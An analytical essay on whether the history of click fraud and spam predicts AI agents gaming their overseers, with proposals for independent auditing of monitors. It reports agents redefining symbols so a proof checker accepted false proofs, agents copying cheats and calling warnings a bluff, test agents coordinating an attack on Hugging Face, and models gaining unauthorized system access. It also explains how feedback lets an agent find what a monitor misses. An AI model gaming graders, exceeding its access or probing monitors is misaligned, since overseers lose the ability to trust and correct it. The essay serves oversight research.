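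On December 3, 2026, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up safety teams and engage outside auditors by December 31. The other dates come from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the end of December, the companies are also to announce a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

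### Who hires the auditor and what it can see

Under this plan, each company hires its own auditor. Reuters reports no rules on what the auditor may see, whether it must publish its findings, or how to keep a company from replacing an auditor it dislikes. An auditor that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. To remedy this, all six companies could pay into a common fund, and someone else could assign the auditors for fixed terms. Auditors also should not earn more for finding problems, since that would encourage them to exaggerate.

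An auditor who sees only the cases a monitor flagged can count false alarms but not misses. Suppose misconduct occurs in 1,000 of a million agent sessions and the monitor catches 200. An auditor who read 3,000 random unflagged sessions would expect to find two or three of the 800 misses, with about a 9% chance of finding none. Planting 200 acts of misconduct would be more informative, since the monitor would catch about 40 of them if they were as hard to detect as the real ones. The auditor would need permission to plant them without telling the staff who run the monitor.

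The auditor should also check what the AI developer did about a sample of alerts. Ads reached known bots partly because buyers could ignore accurate warnings, and a developer could likewise have a good monitor whose alerts nobody reads.

The auditor could publish the monitor's miss rate and false alarm rate, the systems it examined and any access the company refused, but keep the test cases secret, because publishing them could help people, or models trained on the published text, get past the monitor. The Media Rating Council's audits are confidential, so an advertiser can see that a service is accredited but not how well it performed. Published results would let customers and regulators compare developers and make it harder for a company to replace a critical auditor unnoticed.

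## How far the history of fraud predicts the behavior of AI agents

The older cases are a guide to AI agents only if agents resemble fraudsters, and overseers resemble the programs that fraudsters fooled, in the ways that matter. The inference rests on five premises:

1. An AI overseer scores proxy signals, not what its owner cares about.
2. An agent gains something by passing.
3. The agent can find out what passes.
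4. Defenses that worked on fraudsters also work on agents.
5. The losses that remain are small enough to tolerate.

The first three imply that agents will manipulate their overseers, and the other two imply that people can keep the problem under control, much as search engines and ad networks have. Someone who accepts only the first three should expect manipulation without expecting the old remedies to contain it.

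### When the check is exact

Click counters recorded almost nothing about the visitor behind a click, whereas an AI overseer can read everything an agent writes and, for some tasks, check the result exactly. A proof checker's result, for example, does not seem to be a proxy signal, because the checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the ones before, so a fluent but wrong argument fails.

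But a proxy can return. In the Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements, and they honestly solved 37 in just under an hour, as The Next Web reports. One agent then found that it could make a statement trivially true by changing what the symbols in it meant, without changing the text. The checker correctly accepted the resulting proofs as valid, but they didn't prove the original statements, as the researchers had wanted. The grader measured only whether a file passed.

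Exact checks still help a great deal because the owner can close a gap like this one, unlike the gap between a page's links and its usefulness, which nobody can close. But most of the work people give to agents has no exact check.

An overseer can also read an agent's written reasoning, which no ad network could do with a fraudster. That reasoning is a proxy for the process inside the model that produced the action, and it may be becoming a less reliable one. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This can happen without either model hiding anything, because a more capable model may need to write less down.

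### An agent with no use for money

A click fraudster wants money, but an agent cannot spend its score, and a grader's approval usually changes nothing in the model once training is over. "Gain" may therefore seem the wrong word for what an agent gets by fooling a grader.

The premise that manipulation follows gain still holds for AI agents if "gain" means only that training made high-scoring behavior more common. A habit that training rewarded can persist after the rewards stop, whether or not the model wants anything. We should therefore expect manipulation in different places than with fraudsters, who go where the payout is high and leave when it falls. An agent may cheat on a job where nobody benefits because the job resembles one on which cheating used to score well.

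In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to the AI safety organization Redwood Research, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents that began looking for a way to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake, whereas a spammer who found a product impossible to sell would have moved on to another.

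Anthropic had incidents of its own that summer, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The profit condition would not have predicted either fault, because it assumes someone who weighs gains against losses.

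Even if most models are not inclined to cheat, a low rate of cheating per job can produce many cases. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), thought most current models were "pretty well aligned", though he remained very worried about future ones. Most people do not commit click fraud either, but it became a large business because one person with a script could do the work of thousands. An operator can likewise run thousands of copies of an agent.

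### Whether training can remove the motive

Developers can try to train a model out of misconduct, which nobody could do with spammers. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several methods that Anthropic tried. In its tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average when given fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

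Researchers trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI facing similar dilemmas resisted temptation, but this lowered its rate of misbehavior only to 15%. In many of these examples, the AI ignored the chance to misbehave. The rate fell to about 3% when the researchers used examples in which the AI discussed its ethical reasons, and to about 1% when they roughly tripled the amount of text.

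A very different set of examples, in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice, worked just as well with 1/28 as much text. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

Training on the look-alike dilemmas improved the test score but did not reduce misconduct on separate, broader audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have thought the model much safer than it was. The model trained on advice did best on the broader audit. Its training looked nothing like the test, so its good score is better evidence of a general change. Like the model trained on dilemmas, the program that recognized fake hotel reviews generalized poorly. It did well on reviews by paid workers but much worse on Yelp reviews.

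None of this shows that training can stop agents from cheating their graders. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect these methods to reduce the risk of reward hacking when a model trains on tasks that encourage it. Some of the improvements they found survived further reinforcement learning, but this training rewarded harmless behavior, so it did not work against those improvements.

Later evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes AI agents that retrained small open models to reduce ten kinds of misconduct, such as privacy violations. The agents improved benchmark results for all ten without making the models less capable. Anthropic cautions that the benchmarks are only proxies for misconduct in real use, and that nobody checked whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks. In December 2026,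 Lindsey wrote that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

Training can therefore weaken the tendency to misbehave, in some tests by a lot. But as long as a grader gives full marks for cheating, one part of training rewards behavior that another part discourages. Fixing the grader is more reliable. It may also prevent other misconduct, because models that learn to cheat on coding tasks can start misbehaving elsewhere. Golechha and colleagues saw some of this effect in open models too, so it is not limited to Anthropic's training methods.

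### An agent that never learns whether it passed

The most encouraging difference between agents and fraudsters is probably that an agent in ordinary use often doesn't find out whether its deception worked. Spammers could check their rankings every morning, and click fraudsters could check their earnings. An agent's conversation often ends once it submits its work, and the next copy starts with no memory of it.

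An agent that learns whether each attempt to cheat worked can succeed far more often against the same monitor than one that doesn't. Suppose an agent knows 100 ways to cheat, the monitor misses just one of them, and getting caught has no further consequences. If the agent picks a method at random each time and never learns the result, it will succeed in about 100 of 10,000 attempts. If it sees each result and never repeats a failed method, it will fail about 50 times on average before it finds the one that works. It can then use that method every time, for about 9,950 successes.

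Agents do get feedback in some settings, however. In training, they receive scores for thousands of attempts, and coding agents can run the visible tests themselves. A sentence in the instructions may be enough to prompt cheating, since Vaid found that telling lone agents how the grader accepted work made many of them cheat. In the DeepMind experiment, the agent that discovered the flaw saved it in its memory as a breakthrough worth keeping for future runs. Every accepted proof also went automatically into a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the false proofs and worked out how to exploit the flaw.

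An agent with a lasting memory or a shared library is in much the same position as a fraudster. An agent without either has to rely on what it learned in training and what it can infer from the task. An overseer can exploit this by withholding the reasons for a rejection, or by preventing one copy of an agent from reading another's results. These restrictions also hurt honest agents, which need error messages to fix their mistakes.

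### Threats that an agent may not fear

Many of the most effective defenses against fraud relied on money or the law. Banks closed accounts, and a judge sentenced Zhukov, who ran the Methbot ad fraud, to ten years in prison. An agent has no bank account to close and may not fear prosecution.

The DeepMind agents' instructions warned that the system would detect any attempt to bypass the checks and would give the work no credit, but only the flawed grader enforced this. Nine of the 100 agents dismissed the rules outright. Another five refused to cheat at first but later did, and one agent reasoned that the threat "now appears to be a bluff" after seeing others cheat without consequences. A person might reason the same way, which suggests that a credible threat can influence some agents. But many of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance,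 so visible enforcement may not be enough either.

An agent's operator has a bank account and can be sued. If a fraudster uses agents to click on ads, every defense that works through money still applies, including those that rely on payment processors. If the agent cheats because of its training, its operator may be the first victim, like a shop whose coding agent changes a failing test so that it passes. Fining that operator makes sense only if the operator could have noticed the problem or chosen a better model. The developer is usually in a better position to fix cheating that comes from training.

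Some older defenses against fraud don't depend on fear of punishment, and these should transfer best to AI agents. A pricing rule that makes extra clicks worthless works on anyone who wants the money, and a record that the agent cannot edit works regardless of the agent's goals.

### What a developer can do that an ad network could not

When an agent cheats, its developer can rerun it to find out why, whereas investigators could not replay 2014 with one fact changed to see whether Zhukov would still set up Methbot. The developer can restore the same files and instructions, run the model 100 times, then change one detail and run it 100 more times. If the model cheats in 30 runs with a faulty test and in two with a correct one, the faulty test is very probably the main cause.

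Such experiments can be expensive. METR (2026), which took no payment from OpenAI, used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models for its independent review of the Hugging Face attack. A rerun may also go differently if the model detects that it is in a test.

Developers can also look inside the model. A language model computes with long lists of numbers called *activations*, which people cannot read directly. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to describe activations in words and a second to rebuild the activations from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description must contain more information about the activations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation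 as a test but its output did not mention this.

A search engine could only guess whether a cloaking site had recognized its crawler. AI developers can sometimes learn whether a model has recognized a test, and they can try to suppress that recognition. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* discusses work by Lindsey's team that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested. If a model behaves worse after such a change, its good behavior in the original test may have depended partly on knowing that it was being tested.

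The description method was trained to reconstruct accurately, not to explain truthfully, so its descriptions can mislead, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their main cases by other methods. These tools also require access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model usually does not have. Attackers can benefit too, because a fraudster who downloads an open model can retrain it to cheat better.

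Inspection also takes time. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks from advanced models, points out that current institutions assume oversight at human speed is good enough. Facebook did not detect one phishing attack until its eighth hour. The DeepMind agents took 27 minutes after the discovery of the flaw to "solve" all 34 remaining problems. Some agents complained through what they thought was a line to the organizers, but nobody read the complaints until the run was over.

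### A thousand copies of one model

Fraudsters have different skills and weaknesses, but a popular model may run as thousands of copies at once. A text or situation that leads one copy to misbehave may do the same to the rest. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns of this risk, and also that agents that are safe individually may not be safe as a group.

Copies of a model do not always act alike. All 100 DeepMind agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet 14 cheated, 24 objected and 62 never noticed what was going on. They had different assigned personalities and saw different things. OpenAI's experiments that led to the Hugging Face attack used tens of thousands of agents on several models, and most of the agents took no part in the attack.

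Correlation between copies of an AI agent matters even when it doesn't change the average number that misbehave. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a 1% chance of misbehaving on a given day. If the copies are independent, about ten will misbehave, and at least one almost certainly will. If they are perfectly correlated, there is a 99% chance that none will and a 1% chance that all 1,000 will.

Whether independent or correlated copies are worse depends on the harm. If a single act would be a disaster, independent copies are more dangerous, because one of them will almost certainly commit it. Correlated copies are worse if the harm requires many agents acting together, or if a company can cope with ten failures but not 1,000. They are also harder to test. A tester who examined 100 copies on one day would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and would need to vary the conditions rather than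 examine more copies that day.

The same correlation can help the defender. A developer who corrects a fault in a model can correct it in every copy the developer runs, whereas one spammer giving up did not make others give up. The correlation can also weaken a defense, because monitors built on similar models may miss the same misconduct.

### Low stakes and high stakes

Ad networks tolerate some fraud. If fraudsters make 10,000 false clicks at $1 each and the detector misses 1%, advertisers lose $100. A detector with the same miss rate would fail against agents attempting irreversible harm, because 100 of every 10,000 attempts would succeed.

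Suppose we wanted a 95% chance that none of the 10,000 harmful attempts would succeed. If the attempts are independent, the monitor could miss no more than about one attempt in 195,000. To be 95% confident that its miss rate was that low, a tester would have to plant nearly 600,000 harmful attempts and see the monitor catch every one.

In 2021, Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who also proved the result about reputation systems, defined this distinction more precisely. He called a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and only average performance over a long period matters. That period must be much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the AI. The AI also must not be able to seize control or corrupt its own training before people can respond.

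In his formal version, ρ is the most harm one decision can do, k is the number of decisions the AI makes before people can retrain it, and T is the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a well-behaved AI, within a fixed multiple of:

ρ × k × √T

Suppose the multiple is one, each decision can cost at most $1, and retraining takes 100 decisions. Over 10,000 decisions, the limit is $10,000, or $1 per decision, which is no better than failing every time. Over 100 million decisions, the limit is $1 million, or 1 cent per decision, so the early mistakes hardly matter in the long run. But if one decision can cost $1 million, the limit over 100 million decisions is $1 trillion, and the guarantee is useless to anyone who could not survive the first few losses.

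Click fraud and fake reviews were low-stakes problems. Each false click or review did little harm, and the platform could refund a payment or update its detector before many more arrived. Because platforms could tolerate frequent failures, the history of fraud provides very little evidence about defenses that must not fail even once.

The problem is still hard when the stakes are low. Retraining helps only if the new scores reflect what people want. Otherwise, it keeps teaching the agent the flaws in the scores. Christiano noted that things could go badly wrong through thousands of small changes, none of which people understood. His mathematical argument is proved only for kinds of learning simpler than neural networks, though he expected something similar to hold for neural networks.

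People can often make the worst harm from one decision much smaller, for example by making an agent's changes reversible or holding a large payment for a day. But an attacker can exploit a rule that applies to each action separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a hacking group that got past safeguards by splitting a campaign into parts and giving them to different agents. Each part may look harmless, so the overseer also has to limit the combined effect of the actions.

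A detector that works well on average is the wrong protection against actions that can't be undone. It is safer not to give the agent the ability to take them. The attack on Hugging Face shows how little can be learned from an average. If OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers would have been 3.5% of them, and missing 3.5% of false clicks would be a good result for an ad network's filter.

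### Eight predictions

Past cases of click fraud and ranking manipulation support some definite predictions about AI agents. Experiments already directly support the predictions about feedback and speed, but there is almost no direct experimental support for the one about penalties for operators.

| Prediction | Historical basis | AI evidence so far | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents will cheat most where a flawed grader rewards it and honest work usually fails. | Spammers produced whatever each new ranking method counted. | Agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for cheats, as Redwood Research found. | Models cheat as often on tasks they can solve as on impossible ones. |
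| Agents that can see what passes will cheat more than agents that cannot. | Spammers and sellers tested pages and kept what ranked well. | Vaid: 30 of 68 agents cheated when told how the grader accepted work, against 4 of 68 without that sentence or any examples. | Hiding results makes no difference across many kinds of task. |
| Training on a known test will improve the test score more than behavior elsewhere. | A detector trained on paid hotel reviews did much worse on Yelp. | Kutasov and colleagues: look-alike dilemmas improved the test but not broader audits. | Scores on new, unrelated audits improve just as much. |
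| Monitors will miss more cheating once agents can learn what they catch. | A spam filter that had missed 94 of 481 messages missed all 481 after a simulated spammer adapted. | Attackers that could test product descriptions on a ranking model did better than those that could not. | A monitor's miss rate stays the same after agents have trained against it. |
| Penalties will change operators' behavior more than agents' behavior. | Closing bank accounts and PayPal accounts cost sellers money and drove some out of business. | Vaid: 68% of agents copied a cheat even though the record showed that an audit had reversed its acceptance. Nobody has tested fines for operators. | Agents stop copying cheats that they see punished, or operators who pay for cheating keep using the same models. |
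| Independent records will expose more cheating than agents' own reports. | Fraudsters faked mouse movements, but ads.txt let buyers check a seller's claim with the publisher. | DeepMind's grader accepted false proofs because agents could redefine the symbols in the files they submitted. | Monitors that read only agents' reports catch as many planted cheats. |
| Cheating will spread among connected agents faster than people can respond. | Facebook detected one phishing attack only in its eighth hour. | The Next Web: agents cleared 34 problems within 27 minutes of finding a flaw. | Human reviewers regularly stop such cheats before other agents copy them. |
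| Monitoring will keep average losses low without preventing rare, severe ones. | Ad networks stayed profitable despite the fraud they missed. | About 700 of tens of thousands of agents attacked Hugging Face. | Agents do high-stakes work for years, with monitoring as the main safeguard, and cause no severe harm despite repeated attempts. |
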